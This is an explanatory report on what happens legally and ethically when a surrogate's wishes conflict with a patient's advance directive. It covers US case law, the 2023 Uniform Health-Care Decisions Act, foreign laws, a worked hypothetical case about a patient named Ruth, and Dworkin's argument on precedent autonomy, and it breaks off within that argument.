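# When a Surrogate Disagrees with a Patient's Advance Directive: Whose Preferences Count, and How AI Systems Should Handle the Conflict

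## What are advance directives and surrogates, and how do they come to disagree?

An advance directive is a record that a person makes, while she can still make her own medical decisions, to govern her care if she later cannot. In it she gives instructions about treatment, appoints someone to decide for her, or does both. A surrogate is anyone who makes health-care decisions for a patient who is unable to make them. Usually the surrogate agrees with the directive, having read it and knowing the patient. But sometimes they conflict, as when a woman has written that she does not want a ventilator and her husband asks the doctors for one. The doctors then have two conflicting accounts of what she wants, and she cannot tell them which is right.

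All 50 US states and the District of Columbia have laws on directives and on appointing a decision-maker (Congressional Research Service, 2016), but the vocabulary varies. Americans often call written treatment instructions a living will, while people in the United Kingdom may make an "advance decision to refuse treatment" (Sedini, Biotto and colleagues, *Advance care planning and advance directives*, 2021). The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) provides a convenient common vocabulary. The Commission drafts model statutes for US states, which become law only where a legislature enacts them.

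### Capacity and the two parts of a directive

A surrogate's power to decide normally begins when the patient loses capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular health-care decision. Under the Uniform Law Commission's definition, a person has capacity if she is willing and able to communicate a decision, with whatever help she needs, and understands its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. For example, she may no longer understand the risks and benefits of different treatments but still know that she wants her grown child to decide for her. She could then validly appoint the child, even though she couldn't give a valid instruction about treatment.

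A diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether a patient has capacity, because the clinician has to examine the patient as she is now. Capacity can also fluctuate, and a patient made delirious by an infection may regain it when the infection clears. In *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan*, Gostin and Weir (1991) quote a 1983 US presidential commission that described incapacity as "not a medical or psychiatric category" but a judgment that the patient cannot understand her situation well enough to make a choice based on it.

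The instruction is the part of a directive in which a person states which treatments she wants or refuses, and in what condition. Much of the argument is about life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation, resuscitation or tube feeding, without which doctors would expect the patient to die. The other part, which lawyers call a power of attorney for health care, appoints a decision-maker. Under the Commission's model, an appointment needs a signed record and a witness, but a person can give an instruction in any way, including orally. Federal law defines a directive more narrowly. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes it as a written instruction recognized under state law, and counts the appointment document as one example.

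People are generally advised both to write instructions and to appoint someone they trust, because that person can handle situations the patient did not foresee. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) observe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that no directive, however detailed, gives clear guidance for every clinical situation. Sedini and colleagues, citing a Council of Europe document, note that a very precise instruction leaves doctors no room to adapt it, while a very general one leaves them unsure whether it applies to the case. But when a patient does both, the appointed person may disagree with the written instructions.

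### Agents, default surrogates and guardians

Surrogates get their authority from the patient, the law, or a court. An agent, whom many states and hospitals call a "health-care proxy", is someone the patient appointed in a directive. If the patient appointed nobody, the law supplies a default surrogate. The Uniform Law Commission puts first anyone the patient chose informally, then a spouse, then adult children and parents equally, and so on to friends who know the patient's values. A guardian is someone a court appoints to make personal decisions for another person, sometimes including medical ones.

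In this report, "surrogate" covers all three kinds, but older writing may use it more narrowly. A 2001 report by the American Medical Association's ethics council used "proxy" for the person the patient had chosen and "surrogate" for everyone else. The Commission's 1993 act used "surrogate" only for the default kind.

The source of a surrogate's authority matters once a dispute begins. An agent can cite the patient's decision to trust her. A default surrogate has only a general presumption in favor of relatives, which the council justified on the grounds that families usually know the patient's values, helped to form them, care most about her welfare, and are part of what gives her life meaning. A guardian has a court order, which may not reflect anything the patient chose.

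### The order of standards

A surrogate is supposed to set aside her own preferences. Writers on medical ethics usually give her three standards to apply in order. If the patient left an instruction that covers the situation, she should follow it. If there is none, she should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can tell what the patient would have chosen, she should choose what is in the patient's best interests. The usual reference for this hierarchy is Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989).

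Under substituted judgment, a surrogate deciding about dialysis for a comatose man has to work out what he, with his outlook, would have decided in those circumstances. The American Medical Association's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity*, an opinion in its code of ethics, directs doctors to help the surrogate draw on the patient's views about how life should be lived, how he told his own life story, and his attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. Surrogates do this imperfectly, matching patients' choices in hypothetical cases about 68% of the time, according to Shalowitz and colleagues.

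The best interests standard concerns what is good for the patient, not what she would choose. The surrogate weighs the pain a treatment would cause, the chance and size of the benefit, any impairment it would leave, and the quality of life as the patient herself experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that this is the only standard available for patients who never had capacity, because they have no earlier competent self whose choice anyone could reconstruct.

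Statements of the order differ on whether the directive is a standard of its own or evidence used in substituted judgment. In 2001, the Association's ethics council listed the documented directive as a separate standard, ahead of substituted judgment. The Association's current opinion places it inside substituted judgment, as the first item of evidence about what the patient would choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise treats honoring a directive as "an aid to Substituted Judgment". The difference matters because a directive that is its own standard settles the decision once it applies. If it is instead evidence, a surrogate who knows the patient well may have better evidence, which could in principle outweigh it.

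The order took shape in American courts. Before 1976, doctors, sometimes with the family, mostly decided by their own view of the patient's interests, and the law had not settled who could decide or by what test, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. That year, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *In Re Quinlan*. Joseph Quinlan wanted authority to stop the respirator sustaining his daughter Karen, who had no realistic prospect of regaining consciousness. The judges had no doubt that Karen could refuse the respirator if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval". They thought her reported remarks to friends were too weak to show what she would choose, but they still allowed substituted judgment by letting her guardian and family give "their best judgment" on that question.

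The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) made explicit evidence of a patient's wishes more important. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked the hospital to stop tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". The justices assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse tube feeding, but held that Missouri could demand clear and convincing proof of the patient's own wishes and need not defer to her family. Missouri's courts later found that the proof existed, and she died about ten days after doctors withdrew the feeding, as Gostin and Weir report. Also in 1990, Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals, nursing homes and other Medicare and Medicaid providers to tell patients about their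 rights under state law and record whether they have a directive. These duties are now set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for providers*. So the patient's own recorded words came first and the family's account of what she would have wanted came second, with the older standard of her interests as the fallback.

Neither the ruling nor the act settled what happens when a patient's recorded instructions conflict with the wishes of the patient's chosen surrogate. The majority in Cruzan expressly left open whether a state must defer to a surrogate the patient had chosen. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring, thought the Constitution might well require it, and called the appointment of a proxy an "equally probative" source of evidence alongside explicit instructions. She was worried about patients who had left no instructions.

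### Kinds of disagreement

Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, separates conflict over who should be the surrogate, as when two brothers each claim the role, from conflict over what the surrogate decides. A surrogate's disagreement with a directive is the second kind. It takes several forms, which people tend to confuse. It helps to ask whether each is a dispute about fact, which more evidence could settle, or about authority, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

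Most discussion concerns a surrogate who wants treatment that the patient refused. Lawrence (2009), in a case commentary also titled *Deciding for Others*, considers a fictional Mr. Abbot, aged 70, who had asked in his directive not to be resuscitated if he developed dementia and could not recognize family or friends. He now has dementia, but he strolls the grounds of his nursing home and enjoys art and music therapy. When he develops pneumonia, his children acknowledge the directive but insist that doctors disregard it and intubate him, because he is enjoying his life.

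A surrogate may also ask doctors to stop treatment that the patient requested in advance, for example by using the Commission's model form to direct that life-sustaining treatment "always be given to me". Courts have a reason to treat the two kinds of conflict differently. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can still be corrected, while a mistaken withdrawal cannot. That reasoning bears on how much proof to require before stopping treatment, but it does not settle whose wish should govern once that proof exists. If the doctor and surrogate agree on what the patient wrote, what she meant and what condition she is in, and the surrogate still wants the opposite of what she asked for, their dispute is purely about authority, whether the surrogate wants to continue treatment or stop it.

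Surrogates seldom leave it there. They give a reason, and the reason determines what sort of dispute it is.

Some say that the instruction does not apply. An instruction applies if the patient's actual condition and the proposed treatment are the ones it describes. Whether they are is a question of fact, partly about medicine and partly about what the patient meant. Lawrence finds considerable doubt about this in Mr. Abbot's case. Many hospitals record "do not resuscitate" and "do not intubate" as separate orders, so his refusal may not cover intubation. Dementia brings good days and bad days, and he did not indicate whether one bad day was enough for his instruction to apply.

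A surrogate may instead report that the patient changed her mind. This too is a dispute about fact: whether she said it, what she was talking about, and whether she understood it at the time. Such changes do happen. In one survey that Lawrence cites, a tenth of respondents who had not wanted mechanical ventilation had changed their minds three years later. In another report, staff took a nursing-home resident's living will to mean that he refused resuscitation, but he told the hospital doctors that he wanted treatment if his condition was treatable. The evidence is weaker when the patient can't speak for herself and the only witness is the surrogate who wants the treatment. If the patient had already lost capacity when she spoke, the dispute is also about whether a wish voiced without capacity has the authority to override one made with it.

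A disagreement is hardest to settle with evidence when the surrogate accepts that the directive is clear, applies, and was never withdrawn, but thinks following it would now be bad for the patient. Evidence about likely outcomes is still relevant. In one study of elderly patients with severe pneumonia who needed intensive care, 40% died, and the survivors spent an average of 15.6 days in the unit, which a confused patient might find bewildering and frightening. In another study, of nursing-home residents with dementia who had a lower respiratory infection, about a third had died after three months and 46% were alive with no decline in function. A doctor and a surrogate could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether anyone may, for the patient's present good, override a refusal the patient made while competent.

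Lawrence concludes that Mr. Abbot's family should make the final decision about intubation. Much of the argument rests on doubts about what Mr. Abbot meant and what he failed to foresee, and those doubts would not let a family override an instruction that plainly applied. Lawrence also holds that decision-makers may weigh things other than the patient's autonomy, which is a claim about authority and needs its own defense. Lawrence concedes that relatives who override the plain reading of a directive may be substituting their own preferences for the patient's. The Cruzan majority made a similar point more gently when it described the feelings of close relatives as "not at all ignoble or unworthy, but not entirely disinterested, either".

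### The case of Ruth

Ruth, an invented patient, is 81. Eight years ago she signed a directive refusing ventilation if she had a lasting condition that stopped her from communicating with people she cares about, caring for herself and recognizing family. The wording is close to one of the choices on the Uniform Law Commission's model form. In the same document she named her daughter as her agent but did not give her leeway, meaning permission to depart from the instructions when her daughter thinks that would be in Ruth's best interest. On the model form, a person gives leeway by marking a box. Someone who leaves it blank is telling her agent to follow the instructions even if the agent thinks something else would be better.

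Ruth now has dementia and lacks the capacity to decide about ventilation. She seems content. She has pneumonia, and her daughter asks the doctors to put her on a ventilator for two weeks. Her daughter says Ruth told her last year that she would want to try it.

In variant A, Ruth still recognizes her daughter. Her directive joins the three losses with "and", so the doctors have to ask whether she meant to refuse ventilation only when all three had happened. In variant B she recognizes nobody, so that doubt is much smaller, although someone could still ask whether she had a treatable infection in mind when she signed. In both variants, her daughter's account is the only evidence of last year's conversation, and nobody has established how far the dementia had gone by then. Even if the doctors give that conversation no weight, her daughter can still argue that Ruth is contented and might survive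 this illness, and ask why a form signed eight years ago should stop them from treating her.

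## What does the law say when they disagree?

In the United States, the answer depends on the state. The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 act covers these disagreements, but only some states have adopted it. Delaware replaced the Commission's 1993 act with the new one through a bill from the Delaware Senate (2024), which the governor signed on September 30 of that year. Utah's version took effect on January 1, 2026. The Delaware Code's *Duties of agent and default surrogate* (2025) and the Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025) state the act's central rule on surrogates' duties in almost identical words. The Hawaii Senate's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care* (2025) reached a conference draft, and legislators considered another Hawaii Senate bill to adopt the act in 2026. Older rules still matter elsewhere. *Surrogate Selection*, by the law professor Thaddeus Pope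 (2010), lists ten states that had adopted the 1993 act by 2007, including California and New Mexico.

### The surrogate's duty to follow the directive

Section 17 of the 2023 act applies to both agents and default surrogates. A surrogate must decide according to the patient's direction in a directive, and the patient's other goals, preferences and wishes as far as the surrogate knows them or could reasonably find them out. The surrogate may decide by the patient's best interests only if the directive gives no direction and the surrogate cannot learn what the patient would want. So a surrogate who accepts that a refusal is clear and applies may not appeal to best interests because she thinks the refusal is bad for the patient.

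A surrogate who does get that far has to give "primary consideration" to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise. The Commission's examples are a patient who shows pain during a treatment and one who shows pleasure in an activity that a treatment might end. The surrogate must also consider the patient's values and the risks and benefits of the treatment. At every stage she owes the patient a fiduciary duty, which means she has to put the patient's wishes and interests first even when she would choose differently herself.

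A patient can loosen these rules for her agent by marking the model form's flexibility box, which Ruth left blank. The agent may then apply the instructions flexibly if she thinks that would be in the patient's best interest "based on what my Agent knows about me". The Commission adapted the box from a Maryland form because of a growing concern that people write detailed instructions that are poorly informed and become outdated as their preferences change. In its comment, the Commission says the box gives the agent more leeway than section 17 would otherwise permit, which confirms that the default is strict.

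A blank box has the same legal effect whether the patient left it blank deliberately or never noticed it. The agent she appointed has priority over other relatives, but with the box blank, the agent has no more power over a written instruction than a default surrogate would.

Section 22 sets a separate rule for guardians, who may disregard or revoke a directive only if the court that appointed them expressly orders it. If the patient also has an agent, the agent's decision prevails over the guardian's unless a court orders otherwise. This stops a relative from getting around a directive simply by becoming the patient's guardian.

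### A gap in section 17

Section 17 requires a surrogate to follow both the directive and the patient's other wishes. These usually agree. But if a man signed a refusal of tube feeding and had often told his son he would put up with anything to see his grandchildren grow up, the son cannot follow both, and the act has no rule about which comes first.

Both readings have some support. The Commission's comment describes section 17 as a substituted-judgment standard, which favors treating the directive as evidence that the son could try to outweigh with what his father told him. The flexibility box favors putting the directive first, since patients would have little reason to mark it if a surrogate could set aside a written refusal whenever the patient's general outlook pointed the other way. But the wording of the box covers only an agent who thinks something else would be better for the patient,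 not one who reports that the patient *wanted* something else.

Two other provisions narrow the gap. The act counts spoken directions as instructions, and under section 7 a later instruction revokes an earlier one to the extent that they conflict. The Commission gives the example of a medical order that records a different preference from an older directive, in which case the newer preference governs. If the man told his son last month, while he had capacity, to accept a feeding tube, his earlier refusal no longer stands, so there are no competing instructions to rank.

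The gap remains for wishes that predate the directive, for values too general to amount to a direction, and for anything the patient expresses after losing capacity. The Commission's comment allows a surrogate to consider these later expressions, but the drafters did not specify how much they should count against a written instruction. It can also be hard to tell whether a remark was a direction. The act defines an instruction as a direction that indicates a person's "goals, preferences, or wishes", so the same remark over dinner might be a new instruction that cancels the old one, or only background.

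### Who can cancel an instruction

Under section 15, a patient can revoke an instruction by any act that clearly shows she means to, including telling a nurse. She keeps this power until a court, or a clinician who has examined her, finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke. If she objects to the clinician's finding, the law presumes that she has capacity until a second clinician confirms the finding.

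A patient found unable to decide about one treatment may still be able to revoke her directive. The Commission's example is a woman who cannot understand a complex medical decision but knows, after a falling-out, that she no longer wants her sister to decide for her. Revoking a treatment instruction is harder, because the patient has to understand what the instruction would do, including its main risks and benefits. A patient who cannot understand the risks and benefits of a ventilator probably lacks the capacity to revoke an instruction about one.

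The act gives the patient the power to revoke, and an agent's listed powers do not include it. An agent who learns that the patient has revoked must tell the responsible clinician as soon as feasible. A clinician who hears a new instruction must make sure it goes into the medical record with its date. In a later dispute, a doctor's dated note will carry more weight than a relative's memory.

For mental health care only, the Uniform Law Commission offers states an optional rule that lets a person give up in advance the power to revoke her directive during a psychiatric event she specifies, such as an acute crisis. Lawyers call this a Ulysses clause. Because it permits clinicians to disregard an otherwise valid revocation, two witnesses must be present and attest that, to the best of their knowledge, she understood the clause and chose it freely. Utah's legislature left the option out when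 it enacted the Commission's act.

The rules are stricter when the surrogate wants to stop treatment and the patient wants to continue it. If a patient disputes a finding that she lacks capacity and asks for life-sustaining treatment, doctors cannot withhold it just because a second clinician agrees with the finding. The Commission explains that it wanted a court proceeding before anyone removed such treatment over a patient's present opposition. Section 19 protects people with long-term disabilities who routinely use a ventilator or feeding tube and have not objected to it. A surrogate generally cannot agree to withdraw it unless the patient expressly authorized that, or her health has declined severely and permanently and she has given no sign of wanting the treatment. These provisions reflect a concern about irreversible mistakes that the Supreme Court also expressed in *Cruzan*.

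### What clinicians have to do

Section 21 requires clinicians and hospitals to comply with the patient's instruction, with the surrogate's reasonable interpretation of it, and with surrogate decisions that meet section 17. Clinicians therefore have to judge whether a surrogate is interpreting the instruction or contradicting it. If the instruction plainly covers the case and the surrogate asks for the opposite, she is contradicting it, and clinicians have to follow the instruction unless she can point to some other wish of the patient's that would make her decision meet section 17. If the instruction is ambiguous, they have to accept the surrogate's interpretation as long as it is reasonable, even if they would have read the instruction differently.

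Clinicians may refuse to carry out an instruction or a surrogate's decision in some circumstances, such as when it calls for care that is unavailable or outside generally accepted standards. They must then inform the surrogate, try to transfer the patient to someone who will comply, and keep her alive and comfortable in the meantime. If they refused because the care falls outside accepted standards and no transfer is possible, the Commission suggests sustaining her for at least ten days, during which the family can look for another provider or go to court.

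A patient or her estate can sue a clinician who intentionally violates section 21. The act provides for actual damages or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, and the Commission suggests setting the sum at $50,000. The Commission included the fixed sum because actual damages in these cases are often too small to encourage anyone to comply.

Section 23 protects clinicians who, in good faith, comply with a surrogate they reasonably believe has authority or follow a directive they reasonably believe is valid. Surrogates have more protection because they need only make their decision in a good-faith effort to comply with section 17. The Commission notes that the decision itself does not have to be reasonable.

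A hospital that has the directive in its files may find it hard to show good faith. Pope describes *Cardoza v. USC University Hospital* (2008), in which California doctors gave a woman aggressive treatment at the request of her son, who was her agent. His sister sued, alleging that the hospital had not complied with their mother's directive. The appeal court held that the son had no authority to contravene the directive, so the hospital could not have followed him in good faith and had no immunity. The case predates the 2023 act, but section 23 depends on similar ideas of good faith and authority.

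### Why clinicians seldom replace a surrogate

A clinician who thinks a surrogate is ignoring the patient's instructions can try to have someone else decide. Under the 2023 act, if a default surrogate is unwilling or unable to carry out her duties under section 17, the clinician may turn to the next person on the act's list without going to court. The Commission suggests asking the hospital's ethics committee first. This is a change from the law in most states a decade ago. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) reviewed statutes in force on March 31, 2016, and found 35 states with a mandatory ranking of default surrogates. Only five of them had a procedure for challenging the top-ranked surrogate outside court.

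The act is less direct about agents, since no section expressly lets a clinician pass over one. But an alternate agent or a default surrogate may act when the agent is not "reasonably available," and the act defines an agent as reasonably available only if she is willing and able to comply with her section 17 duties in time. A clinician who determines in good faith that an agent is not reasonably available has immunity. Using this definition against a daughter at the bedside would be a bold step, and a cautious hospital would more likely go to court. Under section 26, a judge can block a decision that violates section 17, or bar an agent who will not comply with that section from making any decisions.

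Pope argues that courts have become willing to replace surrogates. In *In re Wanglie*, a famous early case, doctors asked a court to appoint someone other than Helga Wanglie's husband to decide about her ventilator, but it appointed him. Pope finds that from the mid-1990s onward, however, courts regularly replaced surrogates who demanded treatment against the patient's directive.

His leading example is *In re Livadas* (2008). Dorothy Livadas was 97, in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on a ventilator and feeding tube. Her daughter and agent, Ianthe, wanted treatment to continue because her mother was "not done". Ianthe argued that her mother had signed several legal papers on the same day and probably gave the living will little thought. A New York court was not persuaded. It replaced Ianthe because her demands contradicted the directive and because she did not appreciate her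 mother's condition. Within weeks, the new guardian authorized the removal of life support.

Even so, Pope reports that clinicians in hospitals usually seem to give in when they cannot persuade a surrogate. In one survey he cites, 72% of physicians and 91% of nurses said they would follow a living will that the family was clearly contradicting, while 17% of physicians would follow the family, mainly because they feared litigation. These answers fit poorly with a general habit of giving in, unless clinicians behave differently when they face an actual relative. In another survey, only 40% of physicians thought they had a duty to overrule a surrogate's wrong decision.

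Clinicians who do go to court often lack proof. Most Americans have no directive, and existing forms may be missing or too vague to help. The surrogate is usually the main witness to what the patient wanted, and Pope points out that surrogates could "manufacture" or at least "polish" their evidence. Many patients also want their surrogates to have some discretion, which makes it harder to prove that a surrogate who departs from the directive is being unfaithful. Going to court can also take more time and money than it is worth, since many of these patients are close to death.

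A clear directive does not guarantee that a court will remove an agent who disregards it, either. In a 2002 New York case, doctors asked a court to remove Yvette Casimiro's agents for refusing to stop life support. Pope thinks the language of her directive clearly applied. The court refused because it was unsure that she had understood what she was signing and because it believed the agents' testimony about her strong religious convictions. Section 17 leaves open whether a written direction or the patient's other wishes should prevail, and here the court favored her other wishes. *Livadas* and the Casimiro case came from the same state six years apart, so a hospital's lawyer could not tell a doctor with much confidence how a court would rule.

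### Georgia and the *Alicea* case

Georgia's default is the opposite of the one in the Commission's form, which binds the agent to the patient's instructions unless the patient marks a box. In Georgia, an agent's directions about withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment prevail over the patient's written instructions unless the directive says otherwise.

Justice Nahmias mentioned this rule in the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea* (2016), a dispute between a hospital and an agent who agreed with the directive. Bucilla Stephenson, who was 91, had named her granddaughter Jacqueline Alicea as her agent. Stephenson had asked not to have her life prolonged if she was dying of an incurable condition, was permanently unconscious, or if "the likely risks and burdens of treatment would outweigh the expected benefits". She had told Alicea that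 she did not want to rely on a machine to live. Alicea had already had to take her father off a ventilator, and Stephenson did not want her to face such a decision again.

In March 2012 Stephenson went into the hospital with pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure. Alicea gave the staff the directive and told an intensive care doctor to call her before putting her grandmother on a ventilator. The doctor wrote this in the chart. Four days after Stephenson arrived, nurses phoned the surgeon, Phillip Catalano, at about four in the morning because her breathing was failing. He had not read the directive or the notes, and he ordered the ventilator. When a nurse asked whether he wanted to call Alicea first, he refused to "scare the hell out of her" at that hour. Alicea agreed to more procedures over the following week, then authorized removing the ventilator, and Stephenson died three days later.

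Alicea sued, and the hospital and Catalano claimed immunity under Georgia's directive statute, but the court refused to grant it before trial. Under the statute, a clinician who believes that a patient cannot understand a proposed procedure must consult the patient's agent if one is available. He may decline to carry out the agent's decision, but he must then promptly tell the agent and cooperate in transferring the patient. Immunity covers a clinician who relies in good faith on the agent's decision, including one who openly refuses to carry it out, but not one who makes the decision himself, even if his choice matches what the agent would have wanted.

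Applying the last condition in Stephenson's directive meant weighing the burdens of a ventilator against its benefits, and Catalano did that alone. Nahmias wrote that the statute is meant to ensure that the will of the patient or her agent controls, rather than the will of the clinician. So a Georgia hospital that interprets a directive without asking the agent does so without the statute's protection. The ruling is narrow, however. The court had to view the evidence in Alicea's favor at that stage, and it decided only the question of immunity, leaving liability for trial. And since Alicea wanted the directive followed, the court had no reason to consider what happens when an agent defies one.

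Catalano had pointed out in his defense that doctors can remove a breathing tube but cannot undo a death. The court answered that a patient and her agent may see a real difference between letting a life slip away and making a loved one order the end of treatment. This responds to the *Cruzan* reasoning about reversible mistakes, because continuing treatment can also impose something the patient was trying to prevent.

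### Rules in other countries

The table compares what happens when a directive clearly refuses a treatment, the refusal applies, and the person with authority to decide for the patient wants the treatment anyway.

| Jurisdiction | Starting point | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US 2023 model act | The refusal binds the surrogate | The patient marked the flexibility box, or later gave a contrary instruction |
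| Georgia | The agent prevails on withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment | The directive specifies otherwise |
| England and Wales | The refusal binds everyone | The patient later gave an attorney power over the same treatment |
| Ontario | The patient's prior capable wish binds the surrogate | A tribunal permits a departure |
| Victoria, Australia | An instructional directive binds; a values directive guides | Circumstances have changed so that the instruction no longer fits the patient's values |
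| Italy | The directive binds the doctor | The doctor and the patient's representative agree to set it aside; a judge decides if they disagree |
| Germany | The representative must give effect to the directive | The directive does not fit the patient's present situation, or she has revoked it |

In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal binds an attorney, the equivalent of an agent, but becomes invalid if the patient later signs a power of attorney that covers the same treatment. The law treats the later appointment as a decision to let the attorney decide. An attorney can make decisions about life-sustaining treatment only if the power of attorney expressly includes them, and an advance refusal covers such treatment only if it states that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

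Ontario is the only place in the table where a surrogate can ask a tribunal for permission to override a wish that still applies. The Consent and Capacity Board may give permission under the Health Care Consent Act 1996 if the patient would probably consent now because the likely result of the treatment is significantly better than she would have expected when she expressed the wish. This test is about medical progress, so a surrogate can use it if her mother refused a treatment that has since become far more effective, but not if her only argument is that her mother is happier than she expected to be.

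The Board also hears complaints from doctors that a surrogate is not following the rules. As Pope described it in 2010, a panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a member of the public could direct a surrogate to consent to a treatment plan, and could pass the decision to the next eligible person if she refused. In one such case, a stroke had left Mary Grover quadriplegic and dependent on a ventilator. Her daughter Marjorie relied on a wish for full resuscitation recorded at a recent nursing-home review. The Board found that this wish did not apply, because there was no evidence that Grover had had her present condition in mind, and refused to follow it "mechanically or literally". It based its decision on her best interests instead and replaced Marjorie as surrogate.

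Victoria asks people to separate their instructions from their values in an advance directive. Under its Medical Treatment Planning and Decisions Act 2016, an instructional directive has the same effect as if the patient were consenting to or refusing the treatment at the time, so the clinician does not need a surrogate's decision. A values directive describes what matters to the patient, and the surrogate has to consider it when working out what the patient would have decided. This avoids some of the trouble with section 17 of the American act, because the patient has marked which statements are instructions.

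Italy and Germany give the doctor and the representative a joint role. Under Italy's Law 219 of 2017, they can set a directive aside only if they both agree, and only if it is plainly unsuitable, does not match the patient's condition, or predates an unforeseeable treatment that offers a real chance of improving the patient's life. Germany's Civil Code requires the representative to check whether the directive fits the patient's present life and treatment and, if it does, to make sure that others respect it. A refusal of life-saving treatment there needs court approval only when the representative and the doctor disagree about what the patient wanted.

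Most of these laws bar a surrogate from overriding an applicable refusal just because she thinks it unwise. They differ more on what makes a refusal stop applying and who decides that it has.

### Ruth's case under the 2023 act

Suppose Ruth lives in a state that has adopted the 2023 act unchanged. Her daughter is her agent and the flexibility box is blank, so the daughter has to follow the instructions wherever they apply.

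In variant A, Ruth still recognizes her daughter. Her directive joins the three losses with "and", so read literally, it does not yet apply. The doctors have to accept her daughter's interpretation if it is reasonable, and the literal reading is reasonable, even though someone could argue that Ruth wanted to avoid advanced dementia in general and did not mean to require all three losses.

Because no direction covers this case, the daughter next has to consider Ruth's other wishes. Last year's conversation favors the ventilator. If the doctors disregard it and nobody can tell what Ruth would want, her daughter decides what is in Ruth's best interests, and Ruth's present contentment counts heavily. Either way, the doctors should provide the ventilator for the two weeks her daughter has requested, unless doing so would fall outside accepted medical standards. The blank box makes no difference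 here, because the daughter is not departing from any instruction.

In variant B, Ruth recognizes nobody, so the refusal applies as written. Her daughter can still argue that Ruth was not thinking of a treatable infection. That argument is weak because the wording makes the refusal depend on Ruth's lasting condition and does not mention why she needs the ventilator. The daughter cannot rely on best interests either. Her remaining argument is the conversation, and its legal effect depends on what Ruth said and how well she understood it.

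If Ruth told her daughter, while she had capacity, that she now wanted a ventilator in this situation, that later instruction revoked her refusal, and the doctors should treat her. The act presumes that Ruth had capacity unless a court or an examining clinician had found otherwise, and a diagnosis of dementia is not such a finding. But the daughter also has to convince the doctors that the conversation took place and was about this situation. The act does not specify how much proof a spoken instruction needs. It lets clinicians assume that a directive is still in effect unless they have "good cause" to believe otherwise, and it leaves open whether the word of the person asking for treatment is good cause. The daughter should also have told Ruth's doctors about any change when she heard about it. If she didn't, a valid revocation would still stand, but the doctors would have a reason to question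 her account.

If Ruth only mused that she might want to try a ventilator, she expressed a wish without giving a direction, a case that section 17 leaves open. The better reading is that the signed refusal still governs, because Ruth chose a form that requires her agent to follow her instructions and did not loosen them. A court could reasonably disagree if the remark was recent, specific and clearly her considered view. If Ruth had already lost capacity when she spoke, her words could not revoke anything, and the case for following the refusal is stronger.

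The doctors may have to act before anyone can settle these facts. They have a good claim to immunity if they honestly and reasonably believe the daughter's account and start the ventilator, or honestly and reasonably believe that the refusal still stands and withhold it. Their position is much weaker if they think the daughter is wrong about what Ruth wanted and treat Ruth anyway to avoid a fight.

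Once the refusal applies and no one can show that Ruth changed it, her contentment has almost no legal weight. The Commission discusses a patient's present pleasure as a factor in best interests, but section 17 does not let Ruth's daughter consider her best interests.

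## Should a patient's past wishes bind the care of the person she is now?

If Ruth's refusal applies, the 2023 act means her daughter cannot override it on the grounds that Ruth is happy and would be better off alive. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a surrogate should be able to do so. Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited and later described. *The problem of value change* recounts that she listened to the same songs over and over and could not remember her caregivers' names. She also enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik called her one of the happiest people he had ever known.

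The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now had a curable illness. Dworkin argued that both her autonomy and her best interests favor following the directive, even though she would die.

### Dworkin's argument for the directive

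Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates with a sailor. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as the sailor's enjoyment of an afternoon on the water. Critical interests concern whether the things a person values come about, even if he never experiences them. If the sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's pleasure in her music is an experiential interest, while her earlier wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical one.

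The argument runs as follows:

1. Competent people have a right to shape their lives by their own values, even when others think their choices unwise.
2. That right covers the whole of a life, including a last stage in which the person can no longer choose.
3. A person with serious dementia can no longer direct her life by her values, so what she wants now does not count as changing her mind.
4. Her critical interests remain hers after she has forgotten them, and they matter more than her experiential interests.
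5. She is the same person who signed the directive.

Therefore others should follow the directive, even if she now enjoys her life.

Precedent autonomy is the claim that a competent choice keeps its authority after the person who made it loses capacity. Dworkin (1986) defends it in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, arguing that we respect choices that seem bad for the person making them because each person is entitled to make a life that fits her own character and convictions. For example, we let people smoke who themselves think smoking is bad for them, and we let a patient give up a treatment she needs so that someone else can have it. In Dworkin's view, a woman who refuses treatment in advance of dementia is likewise deciding what kind of life she wants to have led. A common explanation for respecting such choices, that people usually know their own interests best, would on its own give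 directives little authority, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in conditions they have never experienced.

Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers and learns he had a transfusion, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. His reason is that the deranged man cannot, for now, overrule his earlier decision. The expected regret does not explain the difference, because doctors should treat the competent man even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow.

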